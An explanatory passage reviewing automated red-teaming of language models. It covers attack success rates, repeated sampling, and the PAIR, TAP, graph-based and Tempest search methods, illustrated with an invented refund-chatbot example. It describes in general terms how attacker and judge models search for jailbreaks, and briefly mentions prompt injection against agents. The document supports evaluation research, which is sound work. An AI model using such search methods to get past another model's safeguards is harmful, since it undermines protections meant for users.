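# Tree search and multi-agent debate for finding failures in language models

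## What is automated red-teaming, and why can it be treated as search?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. With language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots and similar products, red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developer can fix the fault before users run into it. *STAR* (2024) adopts a broad definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which describes red-teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

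In automated red-teaming, one language model writes inputs to find failures in another. In the simplest form, the model writes many inputs independently and a program checks the answers. To organise this work better, some researchers later treated it as a search through a tree, in which each branch is one line of prompts or one course a conversation might take. Others have several models criticise one another's output over a number of rounds, which is known as multi-agent debate.

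Most automated red-teaming methods have three parts. The target is the model under test. The attacker is the model that writes the test messages. The judge, which may be a language model, a small classifier or a person, decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as follows: given a goal G, find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. P may be any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) of any length. This is a search problem in the ordinary computing sense because there is a set of possible prompts and a test for whether a prompt is a solution. Most published work concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, but the same procedure works for any goal that a judge can recognise.

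As a harmless example, suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase, and its customer-service chatbot must never promise one after that. A tester wants to know whether a customer could talk the chatbot into breaking this rule. The goal is a reply that promises a refund on a purchase more than 30 days old. The target is the chatbot, and the attacker is a second model instructed to play a customer who bought a kettle 45 days ago. The judge checks each reply for a promised refund. Even here, the tester must decide in advance whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise.

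### From human testers to model attackers

People first did red-teaming by hand, and many still do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an effort at the AI company Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to get chatbots to say harmful things in open-ended conversations. They produced 38,961 attacks and, by their own ratings, succeeded about 35% of the time. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At each turn the interface showed two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to expose a failure.

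The dataset has gaps that more money alone would not have closed. Roughly 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks. Some workers, who were paid per task, reused a template and changed a word or two each time. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and the researchers' informal testing found role-play attacks that the crowdworkers had missed. People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, agreement on the five-point success scale was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 on a yes-or-no scale, and to 0.55 at best when the original attacker's rating was excluded. An automated judge trained on human labels like these learns from data with that much disagreement.

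A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a model to write the attacks. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt, and the judge was a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies. In the simplest version, the attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. This produced half a million distinct questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive reply.

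Showing the attacker examples of questions that had already worked raised its success rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept asking it, so a high success rate can reflect very few distinct faults.

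Perez and colleagues also found that model-written and human-written tests find different failures. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, 37 never occurred in an existing dataset of human attacks. In another experiment, the attacker and target exchanged up to 16 messages. When the attacker tried to provoke the target, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, so testing only opening questions would have understated the problem.

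### Goals, benchmarks and the attack success rate

The shop needs only one goal, but researchers need a shared list of goals to compare methods. Three such lists are common.

Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a collection of short written requests for harmful behaviour, in 2023. It contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so many experiments use a cleaned subset of 50 requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this subset in an experiment on three small open models.

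*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 510 harmful behaviours based on the usage policies of four AI companies. Subjects include cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Of the behaviours, 400 are in text and 110 involve an image. The text behaviours consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, and 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage of background. The benchmark reserves 410 behaviours for final testing and leaves 100 for developing a method, so that nobody tunes an attack on the behaviours used to test it.

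JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. It pairs each with a benign behaviour on the same topic, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. In the shop example, the benign case is a customer on day 10, who should get the refund. Chao and colleagues took 18% of the harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the other 55%. Because of this overlap, good results on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench aren't fully independent evidence.

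The usual measure on such lists is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of goals for which a method produced at least one response that the judge counted as a failure. With n goals and up to K tries at each, it is

ASR = (number of goals with at least one success in K tries) / n.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. If a tester tries 100 attacks for each of 50 goals, and exactly one attack succeeds for each of 20 goals, the ASR is 40%, even though 4,980 of the 5,000 attacks failed. Usage also varies, and Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for each behaviour as the share of test cases that produce it. Researchers disagree about whether ASRs from different papers can be compared at all, in large part because of differences in the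 number of tries.

### Repeated sampling

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. The cheapest attack is therefore to ask again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

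1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives this chance for four values of p, and the number of tries a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

| Chance per try (p) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
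| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/p, so a failure that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many tries to find. If the shop's chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who tries only 100 will most likely see no failures and report that the bot is sound.

One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, without rewording them or raising the randomness above the software's default setting. With one response per request, their strictest automated judge counted no failures. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one failure for 50% of the requests, and a rough check by hand put the figure near 42%.

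Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Under the formula above, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 messages, but is almost certain to appear among a million. Real queries also differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few risky queries can account for most of it.

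Goals differ in the same way, so two lists of 100 goals can have the same average success rate of 1% on a single try but very different ASRs after 100 tries at each goal. If every goal has p = 0.01, the expected ASR rises to 63%. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the ASR stays at 1% however many tries the tester makes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the share of goals on which no try has succeeded then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many goals have a success chance near zero. As a result, the ranking of attacks can change as N grows. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that did worse than another on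 the first try was doing better by the fifteenth.

### Why conversations call for search

Repeated sampling does not use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones. That is tolerable when the tester has one message to vary, but much less so in a conversation. If the attacker considers b possible messages at each turn and the conversation lasts d turns, there are b^d possible conversations. Ten messages per turn give 100,000 conversations over five turns and 100 million over eight. The real number of options is also far larger than ten, since a customer could phrase a complaint about a kettle in thousands of ways. The target's replies vary too, so running each conversation once would not be enough.

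The problem is manageable because some failed conversations come closer to succeeding than others. Suppose one reply from the shop's chatbot repeats the 30-day rule, and another says that managers sometimes make exceptions. Neither is a promise, but a tester would rather continue from the second. A program can make the same choice if a judge gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, instead of a yes or no.

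Scoring partial progress can greatly reduce the number of messages a tester needs. Suppose the chatbot promises a refund only after it has first admitted that exceptions exist and then agreed that this customer might qualify, and that one in ten of the attacker's messages wins the next concession. Three messages written without feedback, in the right order, succeed with probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, so the tester should expect to hold about 1,000 conversations, or 3,000 messages. If the judge recognises each concession and the tester can go back to the latest one to try a different message, each step takes ten messages on average. The whole job then takes an average of 30 messages, because the three steps no longer have to succeed in a single attempt.

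Real targets are less orderly, and a search program cannot reliably identify which replies are progress. It therefore usually keeps several branches and drops the rest, which is called pruning. In the tree with ten messages per turn and five turns, trying everything takes 111,110 messages. Keeping only the three best-scoring branches at each turn, called beam search, takes 130, but the program may discard the branch that contains the failure. If the judge scores friendly replies as progress, the search will favour conversations in which the chatbot apologises warmly but still refuses. There is evidence that branching still helps. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports 84% success against GPT-4 Turbo with several variations per step, compared with 48% with one.

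### Where debate comes from

Debate between models has two origins, both outside red-teaming. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it to help human judges with questions too hard for them to check alone. Two models give their answers and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers treat as something to test in each setting. They also describe the full case for an answer as a tree of arguments and replies, which may be enormous. One debate follows a single path through it, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the best opening move. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used debate without a judge to improve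 models' answers. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67% for a single model to 82%, while a simple majority vote among the copies reached only 69%. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, later applied debate to red-teaming. Several models answer a test prompt and criticise one another, and a separate judge then checks every response, because models that share a mistaken belief may be unable to correct each other.

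## How does tree search find a single prompt that makes a model fail?

Tree search over prompts grew out of a simpler method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker repeatedly rewrites one message based on the target's replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR. The method needs no access to the target's inner workings, so a tester can use it on any model that answers messages.

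### A single chain of rewrites

PAIR works in a loop. The attacker, whose instructions describe the goal, writes a prompt. The program sends this prompt to the target, and the judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. If it does, the program stops. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the judge's score to the attacker's history, and the attacker writes another prompt.

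The attacker receives the whole history, but the target receives only the latest prompt, as the first message of a new conversation. The shop's chatbot would have no record of refusing the same customer three times before. A successful run produces one message that works by itself, which is easier to reproduce than a long conversation.

With each prompt, the attacker writes a short note on what went wrong last time and what to change. In a test against Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, leaving out these notes lowered PAIR's success rate from 93% to 87%. Keeping the notes but leaving out the sample prompts in the attacker's instructions lowered it to 76%.

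Long chains were a poor use of queries. Chao and colleagues found that success was most likely on the first or second query and that each further rewrite added less. In chains of more than 50 steps, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. They therefore ran 30 separate chains of three prompts each, for at most 90 queries per goal. This is closer to repeated sampling with a little feedback than to a deep search.

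With those settings, PAIR succeeded on 48% of the 100 JailbreakBench goals against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, but only 4% against Llama 2-7B and none against Claude 2. Its successful runs against GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. An earlier method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target's internal values to choose a string of tokens and needs about 256,000 queries per goal.

PAIR's success also depended on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of goals with the open model Mixtral as attacker, but on 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it worse at red-teaming, and that it followed the required output format less reliably.

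### Adding branches and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues noticed two weaknesses in PAIR's parallel chains. Many chains opened with nearly identical strategies because they all started from the same instructions and an empty history. Most of the attacker's prompts also drifted away from the goal. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), gives the attacker several attempts at each rewrite and removes any that drift from the goal before sending the rest to the target.

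Three numbers control the search: the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d. The program starts with the goal and repeats these steps at each level:

1. **Branch.** From each prompt still in the tree, the attacker writes b new versions, using the history of that branch.
2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** The judge checks whether each new prompt still asks for what the goal describes. The program deletes those that don't.
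3. **Query and score.** The target answers each remaining prompt in a new conversation, and the judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as success and ends the search.
4. **Prune low scores.** If more than w prompts remain, the program keeps the w with the best scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

The search gives up after d levels. With b = 1 and no pruning, it reduces to a single PAIR chain.

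This is a beam search, as *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds a version of TAP with several attacker personas, sets out formally. Let Sₜ be the set of prompts that the program keeps at level t. The attacker writes b new versions of each, and Vₜ₊₁ is the set of new versions that pass the off-topic check. Then

Sₜ₊₁ = the w prompts in Vₜ₊₁ whose replies score highest.

The levels of the tree are successive drafts of one message rather than turns of a conversation. *Value Probes* (2026) makes the same distinction when it describes TAP as the closest earlier analogue to a judge-guided beam search over conversations.

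### A worked run

Suppose the tester runs TAP on the shop's chatbot with b = 2, w = 2 and d = 3. The customer bought a kettle 45 days ago, and the goal is still to make the chatbot promise a refund. The scores below are invented.

| Level | Message | What the customer writes | Score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Asks for a refund and gives the purchase date | 2 | Keeps it |
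| 1 | B | Adds that the kettle arrived late | 4 | Keeps it |
| 2 | A1, from A | Mentions ten years as a customer | 3 | Drops it |
| 2 | A2, from A | Changes the purchase date to 10 days ago | – | Prunes it as off-topic, unsent |
| 2 | B1, from B | Asks whether the 30 days start at delivery | 6 | Keeps it |
| 2 | B2, from B | Asks the shop to make up for the delay | 5 | Keeps it |
| 3 | B1a, from B1 | Gives the exact delivery date | 7 | Continues |
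| 3 | B1b, from B1 | Asks for a new lid instead of a refund | – | Prunes it as off-topic, unsent |
| 3 | B2a, from B2 | Complains about the courier | 4 | Continues |
| 3 | B2b, from B2 | Asks for written confirmation of the refund | 10 | Stops: the chatbot promised a refund |

The target answered eight messages, two at the first level and three at each of the others. Without the off-topic check, it would have answered ten. Message A2 shows why the check covers the prompt as well as the reply, since promising a refund on day 10 would break no rule.

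The successful message descends from B2, which had only the second-best score at its level. With a width of 1, the program would have kept only B1 and missed it. The program also dropped branch A after level 2, so we don't know whether another rewrite of A1 might have worked. When the attacker wrote B2b, its history contained B and B2 but nothing from branch A or from B1, the most promising reply so far.

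### How many queries the search can send

At level i, the program starts from at most min(b^(i−1), w) prompts, and the attacker writes b versions of each. If no prompt is off-topic and no run succeeds early, the total number of queries is

b × min(1, w) + b × min(b, w) + b × min(b², w) + … + b × min(b^(d−1), w).

For the kettle, this gives 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The first level can then send 4 queries and the second 16. By the third, the width limit applies, so that level and the seven after it can each send 4 × 10 = 40. The ceiling is

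4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries per goal.

The researchers themselves give a simpler and looser bound of b × w × d = 400.

In practice TAP sends far fewer than 340 prompts because it stops at the first success and discards off-topic prompts. The ceiling also excludes the other models' work, which for a run that reached it would be 340 prompts written by the attacker and 680 assessments by the judge, one of each prompt's topic and one of each reply. Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost at under $3 per goal for the commercial targets.

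### Results against models from 2023 and 2024

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on the 50-goal subset of AdvBench. The attacker was Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model than most of the targets, and the judge was GPT-4. The targets included leading models of the time, which newer generations have since replaced. The researchers also labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them.

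| Target | TAP, GPT-4 as judge | TAP, mean queries | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, human labels | PAIR, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 | 88% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 0% |

TAP did better than PAIR on all four targets, whether GPT-4 or humans judged the replies. With human labels instead of GPT-4's, its lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 14 on GPT-4 but grows from 16 to 26 on GPT-4o. GPT-4 also guided the search in these runs as well as judging whether it had worked. A search that stops at the first perfect score will sometimes stop at a reply that the judge has overrated. Some later papers report lower success rates for TAP.

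TAP had a larger query budget than PAIR. It could send up to 340 queries, while PAIR's limit in this comparison was evidently 60, because PAIR failed on every goal against Llama 2-7B and averaged exactly 60 queries. PAIR's designers later used a limit of 90. On GPT-4 and GPT-4o, TAP still needed fewer queries on average, so its advantage there is fairly convincing. Against Claude 3 Opus, however, TAP averaged 116 queries, nearly twice PAIR's limit, and some of the gap between 60% and 24% may come from the extra tries.

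TAP was weakest against Llama 2-7B, succeeding on two of the 50 goals. The other 48 runs never stopped early for a success, yet the average number of queries was only about a fifth of the maximum, probably because the off-topic check removed most of the attacker's prompts. Other methods also made the model fail. In the same comparison, GCG had a 54% success rate with 256,000 queries and access to the model's internals. Plain repeated sampling also produced failures in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

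Unlike in that experiment, Mehrotra and colleagues turned off the randomness in the target's replies wherever they could. Each prompt then has one fixed reply, so a success must come from the wording and not from luck. But the search cannot find a failure that appears in only one of a hundred replies to the same prompt.

After finishing the main experiments, the researchers had a model write 123 variants of the 50 goals to check that they had not tuned TAP to the originals. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 89% of the variants and PAIR on 60%, almost the same rates as before. The variants cover the same subjects as the original goals, so they test new wording more than new kinds of failure.

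Prompts found by searching against one model can also be used as a first test of another. Of 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o and 24 on GPT-4, but only six worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2-7B.

### What branching and pruning each add

Mehrotra and colleagues changed one part of TAP at a time to see which parts matter, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target and the same 50 goals.

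| Version | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No pruning of off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching (b = 1), repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |
| Attacker instructions without detailed examples | 82% | 35.0 |
| Yes-or-no scores instead of 1 to 10 | 86% | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo guiding the search instead of GPT-4 | 4% | 4.4 |

Skipping the off-topic check more than doubled the number of queries, because every off-topic prompt went to the target. The success rate fell even though the program tried more prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the limit on width. At each level the program generates up to 40 new prompts and keeps at most ten, so if enough off-topic prompts get good scores, they can displace every prompt that is still on topic. In the shop example, the target promises a refund to the customer who claims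 to have bought the kettle 10 days ago. A judge that misses the changed date might score that reply highly, and the program would then build its next level from that prompt.

The researchers had considered leaving a few off-topic prompts in the history as a warning to the attacker, but they found that a prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic if the one before it was. Even so, the drop from 84% to 72% is a difference of six goals out of 50 and could be partly chance, so the saving in queries is the firmer result.

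Branching made a larger difference, with the full method succeeding on 18 more goals than the version without branching. A single chain sends far fewer messages than a tree, so the researchers ran the unbranched version 40 times per goal and counted the goal as a success if any run worked. It still did much worse, even though it used more queries.

Most of the 40 chains in that comparison must have been very short, which makes the result harder to interpret. The unbranched version failed on 26 goals, and on each of these all 40 chains ended without success. Since the overall average was 33.1 queries per goal, the failed goals averaged at most about 64, or fewer than two per chain, although a chain could have run for ten levels. The likely reason is that each chain has only one new prompt per level, so it ends if the check rejects that prompt. Branching may therefore help partly because, with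 four versions of each prompt, a branch can continue even if the check rejects three of them.

With yes-or-no scoring, every failed reply gets the same score, so the program cannot tell a near miss from a flat refusal and fills the ten places arbitrarily. TAP still did as well as before, so guiding the search by the judge's ranking of partial progress seems to have helped little, at least for GPT-4 Turbo.

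This may be because the runs were short. The program only has to choose between prompts when more than ten survive a level, which cannot happen before the second level, and a typical run ended after about 22 queries. Ranking might matter more on a target like Claude 3 Opus, where runs were longer, but the researchers tried yes-or-no scores only on GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge has to recognise success correctly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, it reported a success after about four queries, nearly always wrongly, and this ended the search. A simple check for phrases such as "I'm sorry" also ended the search too early, because it counted any reply without such a phrase as a success. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, did better, with 26% success and an average of 78.7 queries. It did not check for off-topic prompts, so this version also lacked one of TAP's two kinds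 of pruning.

### Letting branches share what they learn

TAP remains in use. *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT, gives an example from March 2026 with a width of 4 and a depth of 5. In this example, a score of 0.7 out of 1 counts as success, whereas the original method required the maximum score, so a run can stop when the model has only partly failed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapts TAP to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, to test whether text planted in the material the agents read can redirect them.

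In TAP, the attacker doesn't use results from one branch when it writes prompts in another. *Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) changes the search itself by replacing the tree with a graph, in which a new prompt can draw on several earlier ones. With the paper's settings, the attacker's history can include exchanges up to five links away. In the kettle example, the attacker could then use every earlier reply when writing B2b, including those in branch A.

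They also changed the pruning. The judge scores each new prompt for relevance before the program sends it, and only the ten most relevant go to the target. TAP only rejects off-topic prompts at that stage and ranks the rest later, based on the target's replies. A second group developed another graph-based version at about the same time. According to Akbar-Tajari and colleagues, it keeps TAP's rule of retaining the top-scoring prompts, which saves queries but limits how much information passes between branches.

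Akbar-Tajari and colleagues report 20% success on Llama 2-7B, compared with 4% for TAP, and 94% on GPT-4, compared with 90%. With 50 goals, those are gains of eight goals and two. Their method used slightly fewer queries than TAP on Llama 2-7B, averaging 62.7 compared with 66.4, but more on GPT-4, averaging 34.3 compared with 28.8. TAP's figures for both targets are identical to those in the original paper, so the researchers probably copied them instead of running TAP again. They judged their own results with a July 2024 version of GPT-4 and had three people decide the uncertain cases, which could explain part of the difference.

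Changing the attacker model had a larger effect than switching from a tree to a graph. When Akbar-Tajari and colleagues replaced Vicuna-13B with Mixtral, the success rate on Llama 2-7B rose from 20% to 62%, and the average number of queries fell from 62.7 to 28.1. On GPT-4, the success rate fell slightly, to 90%. Mixtral, the stronger attacker, evidently produced better prompts for some targets than Vicuna could by pooling its failed attempts.

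### Searching over strategies instead of wordings

TAP starts from scratch on each goal, even if the same approach has just worked on the previous 20 goals. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) keeps one tree for all the goals. Its nodes are general strategies instead of finished prompts, ranging from 11 broad families to 164 specific tactics. For each prompt, the program picks a path from the top of the tree to one tactic, and a separate model turns that tactic into a message for the current goal.

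The program chooses its path with a method called a gradient bandit. It gives every option a preference value, picks options with high values more often, and adjusts the values along the path after the judge scores the reply. Related tactics share the upper part of their path, so a success with one also makes the others more likely. The values carry over from one goal to the next, and each goal gets at most ten attempts.

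Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh tested their method on seven targets using AdvBench. They report that it beat TAP, PAIR and two other methods on six of them, with success rates between 45.6% and 97.9%. Some of that lead may come from the tree and the stored examples, which contain prompts that had already worked elsewhere, while TAP has to generate its own. Because the program learns as it runs, its chance of success on a goal also depends on which goals came before.

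*TreeTeaming* (2026) also searches a tree of strategies, but for models that take images as well as text. It contrasts this with TAP, whose tree holds specific wordings. A strategy that fails on many goals is more informative to a tester than a single wording that fails, because it suggests what the target handles well.

*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) replaces beam search with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spends more effort on branches whose trial continuations scored well. MCTS keeps a running value for every choice, so it can return to a neglected branch if the higher-valued ones start to score poorly, whereas beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. The program can apply up to eight rewrites in a row, each from one of eight categories, which allows 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) full-length sequences of categories.

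When a sequence of D rewrites ends with a score of R, the program credits the choice at step ℓ with γ^(D−ℓ) × R, where γ is a discount factor. When γ is below 1, later rewrites get more credit than earlier ones. If γ were 0.9, for example, the first of three rewrites would get 81% of the final score. As in TAP, the target receives each rewritten prompt without the earlier exchanges.

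## How does a search branch through a whole conversation?

TAP and similar methods test each message in a new conversation. A program that searches through whole conversations has to store all the messages, replies and scores so far at each node. To extend a branch, it sends the target the conversation so far with a new message added.

The target's earlier replies then influence its next one. If the shop's chatbot said two turns ago that managers sometimes make exceptions, the customer can quote that back. Refusals also stay in the history, so a conversation that starts badly may be hard to rescue.

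A tester's program can also return to an earlier turn. Programs usually send a language model the whole conversation with each request, so the tester's program can remove the last exchange and try a different message. A real customer can't do this. A customer could still have had the conversation that finally succeeds, but it may be the only success among dozens of attempts.

### Methods that follow one line

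The simplest multi-turn methods never branch. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) describes two of them and uses them as baselines. Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) opens with harmless questions and asks for slightly more at each turn, building on the target's replies. A customer might first ask how returns work, then whether the shop has ever made an exception, and only then mention the kettle. GOAT (Pavlova and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker several known techniques to choose from or combine, depending on how the target reacts.

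If the third turn of such a conversation goes wrong, the program can only continue from there or start again. Starting again also discards the first two turns, which may have been useful.

### How Tempest keeps several conversations going

Tempest is a beam search in which each node is a conversation. A judge gives every reply a score γ from 0 to 10, where 0 is a refusal or a harmless answer, 10 is a complete failure, and the numbers in between stand for partial concessions. For each branch, the program keeps a running sum:

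Γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₜ.

At each turn, it goes through four steps:

1. From each conversation still in the tree, the attacker writes several possible next messages that take different approaches.
2. The target answers each message, and the judge scores the reply. The program adds the score to the sum for that branch.
3. The program copies any partial concession into a record that all the branches share. The attacker reads this record before writing its next messages, whichever branch they belong to. If a series of tactics worked well in one branch, the program gives it priority in the others.
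4. The program keeps the conversations with the highest sums and drops the rest, including those in which the target has conceded nothing.

A score of 10 counts as a success. Otherwise, the search goes on until it reaches the turn limit or has no branches left.

The table shows two turns of such a search on the refund case, with invented scores. The attacker writes two messages per branch, and the program keeps two branches.

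| Turn | Message | What the customer writes | What the chatbot replies | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Asks whether the shop ever makes exceptions | Managers sometimes do | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | B | Says the kettle arrived two weeks late | Apologises for the delay | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A1, after A | Mentions ten years as a customer | Repeats the 30-day rule | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | A2, after A | Asks whether a late delivery could justify an exception | It could | 5 | 9 |
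| 2 | B1, after B | Asks whether the 30 days start at delivery | A colleague could look into that | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B2, after B | Asks for the refund today | Refuses | 0 | 1 |

Message A2 shows the effect of sharing. The late delivery came up only in branch B, but the attacker found the chatbot's apology in the shared record and used the delay in branch A, where it worked better than anything in branch B.

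The program now keeps A2 and A1, which have the highest sums. A1 stays because its first turn scored well, even though the chatbot has just refused, while the program drops B1, where the chatbot had started to give way. Ranking by the latest score would have kept A2 and B1, which have different openings. A running sum favors conversations with early concessions, even when later turns make no further progress.

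Using the sum to judge whether an attack succeeded causes another problem. In one passage, Zhou and Arel count an attack as successful if any reply scores 10 or if the sum passes a threshold. Four vague hints about exceptions might pass that threshold even though no reply promises a refund. Elsewhere they require a reply that scores 10, which is the safer rule.

### What Tempest found

Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, with at most five turns per conversation. They used a version of Mixtral as the attacker and a judge based on GPT-4. They compared one Tempest search with each of the other methods, allowing those methods either one conversation or ten separate ones.

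| Target | Crescendo, 1 attempt | Crescendo, 10 attempts | GOAT, 1 attempt | GOAT, 10 attempts | Tempest, 1 search | Tempest, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.0% | 80.4% | 55.7% | 91.6% | 100% | 44.0 |
| GPT-4 | 31.7% | 70.9% | 46.6% | 87.9% | 97% | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 28.0% | 77.0% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 92% | 51.8 |

The paper lists six queries for each Crescendo or GOAT conversation, or 60 for ten. It concludes that Tempest finds more failures with fewer queries. Compared with ten GOAT attempts, Tempest found failures on about nine more goals out of 100 on GPT-4 and one more on Llama 3.1-70B.

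The claim about queries depends on two different ways of counting. Tempest's 48.2 is the average number of queries in a successful search, which can stop early, while 60 is the number in ten complete GOAT conversations. A tester using GOAT could also stop at the first success. On GPT-4, about 47 goals in 100 would then take no more than six queries each. Even if each of the other 53 took all 60, the average would be about 35 queries per goal. Counted this way, GOAT needs fewer queries than Tempest, though it found fewer failures.

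Zhou and Arel also varied the number of branches. Tempest succeeded on 41% of goals against GPT-4 with one branch and 97% with five, which they take as evidence that exploring several conversations at once is crucial. But a search with five branches also sends far more messages, and more attempts would raise the success rate even without a tree. If all goals were equally hard, five independent attempts with a 41% chance each would succeed on 1 − 0.59⁵, or 93%, of them. The real figure would be lower because some goals are harder than others. Still, GOAT's success rate rose from 46.6% to 87.9% just by starting over ten times.

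With one branch, Tempest did slightly worse than a single GOAT conversation, so most of its advantage seems to come from the number of conversations it tries. Sharing and pruning may explain its remaining lead over ten GOAT attempts, but the experiment does not separate their effects from the effect of the extra queries. No baseline just resends the original request, so the results don't show whether a conversation was needed.

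The comparison with single-message methods is weaker. The paper compares Tempest's 97% on GPT-4 Turbo with 36% for TAP and 33% for PAIR, but those two figures come from HarmBench, which has different goals. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 84% for TAP against the same model on their own 50 goals.

Zhou and Arel credit the paper's idea, experiments and writing to Zochi, an AI system they describe as an artificial scientist. People checked the results and the code, drew a diagram and made the final edits.

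### Monte Carlo tree search through a conversation

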